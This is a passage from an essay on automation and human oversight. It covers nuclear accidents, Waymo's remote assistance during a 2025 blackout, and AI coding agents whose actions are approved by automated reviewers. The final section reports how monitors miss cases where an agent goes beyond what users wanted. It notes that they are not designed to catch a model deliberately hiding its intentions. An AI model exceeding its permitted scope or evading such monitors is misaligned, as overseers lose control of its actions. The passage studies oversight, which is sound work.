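A simulator only partly solves this, because an instructor cannot simulate an unknown fault. Bainbridge concluded that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, using problems that are new to the trainee even if the trainer knows the answer. Such training also has to include teamwork, but the evidence on that is limited. *Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026), a study of emergency medical teams before and after training, describes training in how to adapt coordination as understudied.

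Filling the gaps in a prepared procedure gets harder as an emergency develops. Woods and Patterson (2000), in *How Unexpected Events Produce An Escalation Of Cognitive And Coordinative Demands*, argue that the demands on people rise as trouble spreads through a system. (Their "escalation" occurs within one emergency and does not mean rising levels of automation.) A fault disturbs other parts of the process, so operators have more readings to watch and more explanations to consider. They have to protect the equipment while still working out what is wrong with it, and they have to inform more people and ask more people for help.

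One example is a hydraulic leak on a space shuttle, which controllers noticed several minutes after launch. They could decide quickly whether to abort by comparing the rate of the leak with a limit set before the mission. They had less guidance for the decisions that followed. They changed the order in which the crew would shut down the power units, partly to learn more about the leak, and had to weigh what they could learn against the safety of the equipment. Engineers and controllers responsible for other systems then joined in, and they held a series of meetings on how the leak might affect the planned docking with the Mir space station and the return to Earth.

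Extra people bring knowledge, but somebody has to brief them. *STELLA* (Woods, 2017), a report on a workshop about failures in large software systems, notes that experts usually arrive only after the first responses have failed, so they get the difficult problems in a situation that earlier attempts have already changed. Checklists that seemed clear in the office could be unhelpful or misleading in a real incident. The workshop involved only about 20 specialists, so the report is useful for its detailed cases but can't show how common the problems are.

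Automation can make this worse if it helps during quiet periods and demands attention during busy ones, a pattern the aviation researcher Earl Wiener called "clumsy automation". Woods and Patterson suggest two reasons why designers keep building it. Emergencies that go beyond the textbook are rare, so designers mostly see cases in which the device worked smoothly. Operators also learn to ignore or switch off a device that gets in their way during an emergency, which hides the problem from the people who could fix it.

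### Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry has tried several ways around these limits since the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. The reactor used high-pressure water to carry heat away from its core. When the pressure rose too far, a relief valve opened as intended but then failed to close, and the reactor began to lose water.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a control room light misled the operators into thinking a valve had closed, when the light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The written procedure for a stuck valve was inadequate because it did not state that the reactor would keep losing water unless somebody shut a second valve behind the first.

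Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the lost water. The operators judged the amount of water by its level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor's cooling system. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was uncovered for long periods and suffered severe damage. The Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

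Three of the four conditions for a successful procedure were not met. The operators did not recognise the event, and the instruments made it harder to recognise. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Several gauges went off their scales, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind. That left the operators little time to think between alarms. But the tools were available throughout, since the pumps and the second valve worked. The leak lasted more than two hours, until a supervisor from the next shift suspected the relief valve and had the second valve closed.

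The counting argument does not explain this accident, because others had foreseen it. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also interfered with the emergency flow because the water level was rising. That reactor was running at only 9% power and was not seriously damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had also pointed out the danger. Neither organisation passed clear instructions to other plants.

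When the NRC licensed reactors, it had concentrated on large pipe breaks, even though a 1974 study for the US government had found small leaks much more likely. The Commission estimated from that study that US reactors had already run long enough for an accident like this to be expected. So the control-room operators who have to use a procedure may not foresee an event, even when engineers elsewhere have described it in writing.

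### Procedures organised around symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, operators had to diagnose an accident to choose the right procedure. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, adds that even the correct procedure helped little if the equipment it prescribed was broken or unavailable.

Procedures written after the accident start from symptoms. Operators check whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether water covers the core and whether heat has somewhere to go, and they act to restore whatever is missing. One aim of the NRC's *Task HF4* was to let operators control an upset without first diagnosing the event that started it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) likewise wanted procedures to guide operators from the beginning of an event to a long-term safe state, or to the point where experts might step in. Operators would not have to spend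 time on diagnosis or rely on memorised responses.

In Ashby's terms, this replaces specific responses with general ones. Adding water to a core that lacks it helps no matter which pipe has broken, so one procedure works for many accidents. The approach spread widely. EDF's *PCSR*, a safety report for the British version of the EPR reactor, describes a similar "state oriented approach".

Some plants kept specific procedures as well. Colquhoun, Johnson and colleagues, in *Emergency Operating Procedures Based on Thermodynamic State*, describe two tracks at the Point Lepreau plant in Canada, one for upsets whose cause the operators recognise and another that also covers upsets whose cause they don't recognise. Having both makes sense if a correct diagnosis allows a better response, but operators have to know when to stop trusting their diagnosis and change tracks.

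An early review of the new guidelines, *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, described them as potentially effective in theory but raised a concern about different accidents that share symptoms. A general response is useful only if it suits all of those accidents. If one of them needs the opposite treatment, the operators still have to diagnose which accident they are facing.

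Roth, Mumaw and Lewis tested how far operators could rely on the new procedures in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (1994). Up to 11 crews from each of two plants took part in two simulated emergencies, which gave 38 cases. In one emergency, reactor water leaked into a system meant for lower pressure. In the other, the plant lost the water supply that normally carries heat away, and a relief valve leaked.

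The crews had to think beyond the procedures in every scenario:

- One procedure told crews to find and isolate a leak without explaining how, so they worked from diagrams and alarm printouts.
- At one plant, a procedure for this kind of leak existed, but the steps crews were following did not always lead to it. Even those who reached it found that it did not cover everything.
- Some crews realised that they were going round in an unproductive loop and chose another route through the procedures.
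- No procedure covered the leaking relief valve in the second emergency. Most crews found it anyway, though they first had to separate its effects from those of their own attempts to cool the plant.

In each scenario, at least one crew, or about 10%, had difficulty finding the source of the trouble and responding properly. The study is evidence that the symptom-based procedures had gaps and that most crews could work around them. The 10% figure is not an estimate for real emergencies, because the researchers chose difficult cases and the crews knew they were in a simulator.

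One result comes close to Bainbridge's irony. In a version of the second emergency, crews could start a safety system early if they judged that conditions were getting worse. This would have helped with the leak but might have delayed the return of normal cooling. Most crews did not realise they had this choice, and few showed signs of weighing it. Most let conditions get worse until the procedures gave more explicit guidance.

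The industry also tried to automate diagnosis. According to Woods and Patterson, the diagnostic systems of the early 1980s could not work on their own and added to the flood of data that operators faced during a fault, so the organisations involved abandoned them. But Woods and Patterson think organisations learned little from the attempt, since developers of expert systems later made the same mistake in other industries.

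### Keeping operators out of the early response

Three Mile Island is also a good argument for automation, because the automatic pumps worked correctly and the operators overrode them. One solution is to design a plant so that nobody has to act when the least information is available.

Under the 30-minute rule in German nuclear standards, automatic systems must be able to control the reactor for the first 30 minutes of any accident the designers planned for, without operators having to act. The rule appears to be older than Three Mile Island, so it is not an example of an organisation automating in response to that failure. It gives operators half an hour to check readings and compare explanations before they have to act.

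Under such a rule, the pumps would have kept running for the first half hour of the accident if the automatic protection had also had priority over manual commands. But the leak lasted far longer. After 30 minutes, the operators would have had more time and more water in the reactor. They would still have had the same misleading light and the same training about the water level.

Designers of passive plants have extended the period in which operators do not need to act to 72 hours. Westinghouse's AP1000, which operates in China and the United States, uses gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas to move cooling water after an accident, without pumps or an outside electricity supply. If the accident is one its designers planned for, the plant should keep its core cool for the full 72 hours. Staff then have to refill the water tanks and provide power.

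Placing a large tank of water above a reactor is partly automation and partly buffering. Some valves still have to open, and batteries still power the instruments, but the water absorbs heat even if no one has identified what went wrong. This design removes many opportunities for pumps and people to fail.

Three days is also long enough for outside help to arrive in most emergencies, which makes passive systems a stronger answer than a slightly better alarm. But operators may go a whole career without using these systems in a real emergency. If one fails to start, they need to notice and understand why, and a design that requires no operator action prepares them poorly for that.

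### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake off the coast of Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the electricity grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami far higher than the plant's defences flooded most of the generators and the switchboards that distributed power. It also disabled the batteries that supplied essential instruments and controls for reactors 1 and 2.

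The tsunami broke all four conditions on which procedures depend:

| What a procedure needs | What happened at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|
| A recognised event | Managers believed for hours that a cooling system at reactor 1 was working |
| Working instruments | Operators at reactors 1 and 2 lost their lights and nearly all their readings |
| Tools and people | Water had ruined pumps and switchboards, debris blocked the roads, and three reactors needed help at once |
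| Time | Fuel in reactor 1 was probably melting by the same evening |

The cooling system at reactor 1 was largely passive. Steam rose into a tank of cold water, condensed and flowed back to the reactor by gravity, but this worked only when the valves in the pipes were open. The operators had been opening and closing one valve by hand to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly, as their procedure required, and had closed it shortly before the tsunami arrived. When the control power failed, the circuit that detected broken pipes sent the same signal as it would for a real break, which triggered a command to close other valves.

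The operators could not tell which valves were open because their displays were dark. Investigators later found that none of those on duty had ever used the system in a real operation. That evening, workers used temporary power to restore a water gauge. It showed that water still covered the fuel, which had probably been exposed for some time. This was worse than having no reading, because it supported the belief that reactor 1 could wait.

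The Fukushima plant had guidance for severe accidents, but its writers had assumed that operators would have battery power and could read their instruments. Symptom-based procedures let operators respond without knowing the cause of an accident, but operators still need to know the symptoms, and at Fukushima they lacked that information too.

The staff improvised by powering gauges with car batteries, pumping water into the reactors with fire engines, and going into dark, radioactive buildings to open vents by hand. The problems spread as they worked, much as Woods and Patterson describe. On 12 March, a hydrogen explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had just laid. Two days later, an explosion at reactor 3 damaged the fire engines and hoses intended for reactor 2. All three operating reactors melted down.

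Improvisation worked better at Fukushima Daini, a sister plant a few miles away. The tsunami flooded much of its cooling equipment too, but one connection to the grid survived and the control-room instruments kept working. Workers laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable, much of it by hand, and brought all four reactors to a safe shutdown. The wave was also lower there, so the comparison does not show how much the working instruments helped. But it suggests that people need some power and some knowledge of the plant's condition to improvise successfully.

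The Fukushima accident, like Three Mile Island, was not wholly unforeseen. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's owner, had estimated that a tsunami at the site could exceed 15 metres, but the company ordered more study instead of building defences in time. A higher sea wall or a generator on higher ground would have done more than a better procedure. Organisations still need to prepare for events that nobody has calculated, but this case is a reason to be wary when they call a disaster unforeseeable.

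### Portable equipment in the United States

In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for a loss of all normal and backup AC power, with no assumption about what caused it. The industry's response is called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". It has three phases:

1. Operators use the plant's installed equipment and switch off what they don't need, so that the batteries last longer.
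2. Staff bring out portable pumps, generators, hoses and cables that the plant keeps on site, protected from floods and earthquakes.
3. More equipment arrives from outside. The industry has two national stores, in Memphis and Phoenix, and plans to deliver to any plant within 24 hours.

A plant generally keeps one more set of portable equipment than it has reactors, so it can lose a set and still supply every reactor. Standard connections matter as much as the number of pumps. If a pump can draw from a river or a tank and feed any of several connection points, a few pieces of equipment allow many responses, just as an operator can combine ten actions into 720 responses.

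FLEX differs from both the 30-minute rule and the passive designs in relying on people from the first hours. Staff have to decide which reactor to supply first, find a route around the debris and choose another connection if the first is under water. They have guidelines and practise with the equipment, but the guidelines leave more to their judgement than a procedure for a stuck valve would.

FLEX works only if the batteries last until somebody connects a generator, enough staff are on site, and at least one connection point survives. No US plant has yet needed it in an emergency on the scale of Fukushima, so the evidence for it comes mainly from drills, inspections and engineering analysis. It also does little for an operator who does not realise that it is needed. A spare pump would not have corrected the managers' mistake at Fukushima's reactor 1, where they thought for hours that the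 cooling system was running.

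## Driverless cars at Google and Waymo, 2013 to 2026

In the early 2010s, Google planned to release a car that would drive itself on motorways and hand control back to the driver in difficult situations. Its self-driving project, which later became Waymo, dropped the plan after seeing how test drivers behaved, and set out to build a car that needed no driver. People still helped Waymo's cars remotely, and in December 2025 they could not keep up with the cars' requests for help during a power cut in San Francisco. Waymo then changed the cars to send fewer requests.

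### The drivers who stopped watching

The test drivers were Google employees from outside the project team, who used automated Lexus cars for the motorway part of their commute. According to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), the company told them to pay constant attention and be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so and knew a camera was filming them.

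*Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reported that videos from 2013 showed employees napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. One employee turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. John Krafcik, Waymo's chief executive from 2015, said that the company decided a couple of days after the nap to work only on cars that needed no human intervention.

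The company gave several reasons:

- People trusted the system very quickly once they saw it work, and then found it hard to return to driving.
- Taking over was slow. The company cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and another in which some took up to 17 seconds.
- A driver who took over might not understand what was happening around the car. Krafcik called this lost "contextual awareness".
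- A fully driverless car would also be useful to people who cannot drive.

The last reason is unrelated to operator failure and might eventually have led Google to the same decision on its own. The other reasons match the experiments on takeover time and the idea of being out of the loop.

Google also considered features that would keep drivers engaged, but suspected that this was about as hard as making a car drive itself. Its published evidence for that view is thin, because neither account gives the number of volunteers or the share who stopped watching. By 2017, Waymo also had a commercial reason to call systems that relied on drivers to take over unsafe, since its rivals were selling them. Still, employees stopped watching despite a signed promise and a camera, much the same measures Metrolink relied on to keep its train drivers off their phones.

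The decision fits the five-step pattern a little loosely, because Google reacted to people who had stopped watching, and none of them is known to have failed in an emergency before then.

### The job that remained

When a Waymo car encounters a situation it cannot interpret, remote assistants give it advice or confirmation, but the car still drives itself. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

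Companies differ in how much power they give these staff. In replies to the US senator Edward Markey, Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, wrote that its assistants can only advise. Tesla wrote that its assistants can drive a car directly at up to 10 mph as a last resort. Waymo's reply describes an arrangement close to Aurora's. A car sends a question to a pool of assistants, one of them answers, and the car decides whether to accept the advice. The questions range from whether a passenger has left the car dirty to how to get round an obstacle.

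Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Assistants take seconds on average to answer a car's question, and the cars resolve most questions themselves before an assistant replies.

In Hollnagel's scheme, the car detects the problem, a human assistant advises and the car acts. Nobody watches a particular car, so an assistant cannot stop paying attention while monitoring it, as the Google employees did. But an assistant starts each request knowing nothing about the car's last few minutes, and cannot help with a danger the car has not detected.

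### The power cut of 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a junction with broken traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. In some cases a car also sends an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they worked well in smaller power cuts.

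The timeline below combines the utility's account, reported by Smart Cities Dive (2025), with the account Waymo (2026) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of Waymo's two state regulators.

- At 1:09 p.m., a large outage began after a fire at a substation. It reached about 130,000 customers two hours later. Waymo had detected some dark traffic lights as early as noon.
- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to their depot because its own buildings had lost power.
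- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its service and hurried to park the cars or bring them back.
- The next day, it resumed service in most of the city.

Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble before 5 p.m. But Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, told a city hearing that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. According to SFCTA, the city's transport authority, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

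The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Many cars must have stopped more than once, but some reports mistook the stops for more than 1,500 stalled cars. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the other 60 or so. The 1,593 stops include some in ordinary traffic, so the count overstates the trouble with dark signals.

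Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first withheld the number of stalled cars as a possible trade secret. Waymo released the number three weeks later, but at the hearing in March it still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

The cause was also in some doubt. Outside experts first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile phone connection between cars and assistants, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that the cars might instead have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the queue of requests so badly that delays caused more delays. Waymo says that too many requests arrived at once. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it because Waymo treats data on requests as confidential.

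Smith, a law professor, also questions whether such a car should be called fully self-driving. Under the industry's classification, a "level 4" car must reach a safe state without human help. He says a car that waits for advice in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3, which relies on a person as the fallback. Aurora's trucks are supposed to pull off the road safely if nobody answers.

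### An illustration of the backlog

The numbers in this example are invented, except the fleet size, which is close to the real one. Suppose 800 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. That is 800 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep about 13 assistants busy. The company has 30 on duty, which looks generous until the power goes out.

| Requests per car per hour | Total requests per hour | Assistants needed | Requests that 30 assistants leave unanswered after an hour |
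|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 13 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,600 | 27 | 0 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 67 | 2,200 |
| 10 | 8,000 | 133 | 6,200 |

Thirty assistants can answer 1,800 requests an hour. At ten requests per car, 6,200 of the 8,000 requests would still be waiting after an hour. Clearing them would take almost three and a half more hours, even if no more came in.

The last row is exaggerated in one respect, because a car waiting for an answer cannot reach the next junction and request help again. If each car can have only one open request, the 30 assistants still answer 1,800 requests an hour, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer about every 27 minutes. It spends about six of those minutes driving to the next junction where it needs help and the other 21 standing still. At any moment, about 620 of the 800 cars would be stationary.

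The real backlog seems to have been much milder, since the 829 cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours. But the sudden change from spare capacity to gridlock is realistic, because one blackout made hundreds of cars need help from the same small group of people at once.

Stopped cars also block one another. Smith noticed this in pictures of the blackout and pointed out that assistants might have to free certain cars before others. A system that treats each car's request separately would have trouble working out the order.

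In the example, the company could solve the problem by keeping 133 assistants on call, ten times as many as it needs on a normal day. It could change the software so that each car requested help only twice an hour, which 30 assistants could handle. Or it could take cars off the road, since 30 assistants can support 180 cars when each makes ten requests an hour.

### Koopman's diagnosis

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving vehicles, said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Fortune reported that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. He called the blackout an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and he worried about what would happen in an earthquake.

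Waymo told the hearing that it had not cancelled trips immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and that the utility had been too optimistic about when power would return. These explanations are reasonable for 2 p.m. but less convincing for the hour after 5 p.m., when requests were already piling up and Waymo had known since about 3 p.m. that the outage was serious enough to affect its own depots. Waymo's timeline, published after Koopman spoke, largely supports him.

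If he is right, the failure was mainly the fault of the managers who decided how many cars to keep on the road, because nobody could have done the assistants' job at that volume. A company that focuses on the slow answers may automate the answering without fixing the management problem.

The event was also foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Axios that it was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal rules requiring backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman wanted companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets passed a certain size.

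### Did the update reduce human confirmation?

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out and send that information to its cars, which should then cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively. Waymo says in its filing that this reduces the number of requests to assistants. At the March hearing, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, said that cars meeting dark lights in a regional outage "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

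Waymo designed the update to rely less on human confirmation, at least for dark traffic lights in a regional blackout. It has not released figures from a comparable blackout since, so how well the update works is unknown. Cars can still request human help with other problems, and presumably with dark lights in areas that Waymo has not yet marked. Waymo does not explain whether a person or a program marks the areas. Either way, one decision about a region now replaces many about single junctions, and a mistake could affect every car there.

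Waymo also made changes that rely on people. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals surge. This should help managers act sooner, and it partly answers Koopman's criticism. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but had given the city no numbers.

This is the best candidate for escalation so far. Google removed the driver because drivers stopped watching. The remote assistants who then supported the cars could not answer in time, and Waymo automated some of their answers. In both cases the company linked the change to the failure.

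But the problem was too few assistants for the number of cars, not a loss of skill or attention, so the episode gives little support to Bainbridge's account of why operators fail. Waymo had also been reducing requests per mile for years as its software improved. It would probably have dropped many of these checks without the blackout, though the blackout may have determined when it did so.

### Regulators and new surprises in 2026

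California's regulators responded partly by requiring more from people. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026, which a California State Assembly (2026) briefing calls the department's most significant update since 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists training and licensing standards for remote staff and a duty to report immobilised vehicles. The DMV can also limit a fleet's size or restrict where, how fast and in what weather it drives, so the department can now impose something like Koopman's remedy itself.

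Companies must also answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an emergency zone within two minutes of an order, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*. Software may help to move the cars, but companies need enough people to answer the phone within 30 seconds. In Washington, Senator Markey published a report on 31 March that criticised the industry for inconsistent safety practices and a lack of transparency about remote assistance (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

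The cars also had problems that the blackout update did not address. On 4 July, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped about a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco for so long that some ran out of battery, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a wider pattern of unexpected situations that the cars have "no script to handle".

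Waymo's cars have both driven into floodwater and blocked junctions by stopping for it. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. Waymo issued a software update, but another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars in San Francisco stopped at flooded streets and blocked junctions, and Waymo paused its service there. Making cars more cautious about water could make them less likely to enter floods but more likely to stop and block roads, though it is not known whether the May update contributed to the November stoppages.

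### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's record on crashes is much better than its record in emergencies. Its latest analysis covers more than 270 million miles without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% (841) fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

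The method multiplies the crash rate of human drivers in the same areas by the distance Waymo's cars have driven, then compares the result with Waymo's actual total. According to Waymo's safety website, the human rates cover surface streets but not motorways. All crashes count, whoever was at fault. The published figures imply about 1,026 expected injury crashes and 185 actual ones, a difference too large to be due to chance.

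The reduction in serious crashes is also large, but the estimate is less precise. For the period up to March 2026, Waymo reported 94% fewer serious crashes than expected from human drivers, a difference of 47, which implies about 50 expected crashes and three actual ones. With only three crashes, a 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from roughly 82% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right.

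Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crashes that companies must report to the federal regulator. A peer-reviewed study of an earlier 56 million miles found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful, sober driver would be harder to beat.

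A crash comparison leaves out much of what went wrong in the blackout, because a 40-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stationary car is not a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found that Waymo's cars have a low rate of serious crashes but disrupt emergency services.

The crash figures also do not show how safe the cars would be without remote assistance, because Waymo achieved them with assistants available. The latest analysis includes six months in which Waymo was already reducing confirmation checks for blackouts, and the results did not get worse. But cars spend so little time in blackouts that even a large increase in risk at dark junctions might not be visible in 270 million miles.

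## AI agents: from human approval to automated approval and monitoring

A Waymo car that cannot interpret a junction can send a question to a person and wait. A coding agent is a language model that writes software, runs commands and edits files to finish a task. Like the car, it can stop and ask a person, and it does so before some of these actions to get the user's permission. This makes the user its operator, who can intervene at each request.

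In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each gave a second AI system much of the job of approving agents' actions, partly because users approved nearly everything. Software companies have also begun to automate the review of finished code.

### Why people stop reading the requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally needed the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run local commands without approval. It needs the user's approval to do anything outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet.

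Either way, the requests accumulate. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1 111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), a reviewer tried the default setting in Microsoft's code editor. The agent stopped for approval nine times in one test and 13 times in another, in some cases just to check a word count.

Someone who has to approve many actions, almost all of them harmless, is likely to become less attentive, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as a reason for automating approval and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

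A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests deserve approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed permission, and an automatic reviewer approved 713 of them. If the reviewer's decisions were all correct, a perfectly attentive person would also have approved 99% of the requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

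Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. Users evidently read some of what an agent shows them. But they may reject a plan because they want something different, so the gap does not measure how well they spot danger.

For an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

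Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more other requests. This decline resembles the lapses of attention that Parasuraman and colleagues found in their flight simulator.

Adding a human check to the automatic reviewer would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because testers caught just six of the 116 commands the reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the reviewer's. Like the second safeguard on the van, the testers helped least when the first safeguard had failed.

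The experiment has some weaknesses:

- Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result.
- The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Someone whose company's database is at stake might read more carefully.
- Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had already clicked through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start.
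- A reviewer can catch more danger by blocking more of everything, and Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands its reviewer blocked in this study. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by its employees, it wrongly blocked 0.4%.

These weaknesses make the exact figures doubtful, but they would have to be very large to close a gap between 14% and 89%.

### The decision to automate approval

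Many users had already automated their own approvals, with less protection. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits among Codex users at OpenAI, some of whom switched to a mode with no restrictions, wrote very loose rules, or approved commands they did not fully understand.

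Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026. In this mode, a separate model checks the agent's riskier actions and allows or blocks them. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and on 22 October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week.

Safety and productivity were both reasons for the change. At the launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explained that users could not start a large task and walk away under the existing default. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its business plans shipped about 25% more code changes, although heavier users may have been more likely to adopt it.

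Some parts of the job remain with the user:

- They still set the task and decide what the agent may treat as trusted.
- After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.
- The automatic reviewer is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or do it personally.
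- Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

This is close to what Bainbridge expected to happen to operators. The user previously saw every request but now mostly sees those the automatic reviewer could not settle, possibly after hours away from the screen. They have to work out what the agent has been doing before they can judge whether the next step is safe. Anthropic's experiment does not measure how well people do this, because its testers were present throughout and judged a single command.

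In March, Anthropic reported that the automatic reviewer missed 17% of the cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The test set contained only 52 such actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Auto mode is an improvement for someone who has switched the checks off, but Anthropic acknowledged that it was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

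Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm.

### What other developers did

OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex sessions using Auto-review stop for a person about 200 times less often. In their sample, the automatic reviewer refused seven of 720 requests. The agent found a safer alternative to four of them, so only three reached a person.

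OpenAI's documentation describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox boundaries stay the same. A company can change who approves an action without changing which actions need approval, but the swap also makes it practical to leave an agent unattended for much longer. Trębacz and colleagues caution that Auto-review does not guarantee security and is not meant to catch a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

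Microsoft's editor has two modes that let the agent write files and run commands without asking permission. GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and reviewing code, offers an "autopilot" for its command-line agent. GitHub says autopilot works best with all permissions granted, but warns that the agent can then make any change it considers necessary.

GitHub has also strengthened human approval by letting a company's administrators stop employees from skipping permission requests, according to its *Enterprise-managed settings now support bypass permission controls* (2026). This could bring back the fatigue that led employees to skip the requests.

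Auto mode and Auto-review both fit the first part of the pattern. Operators failed to check requests properly, and the developers documented the problem and automated the checking. But the developers mostly blamed the constant requests rather than the people who stopped reading them. They would probably have wanted fewer interruptions even if users had been vigilant, since an agent that can work overnight is a more valuable product.

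### Code review

Many companies have a second check on software, after an agent or programmer finishes a piece of work. The author submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague usually reviews it before anyone merges it into the main code.

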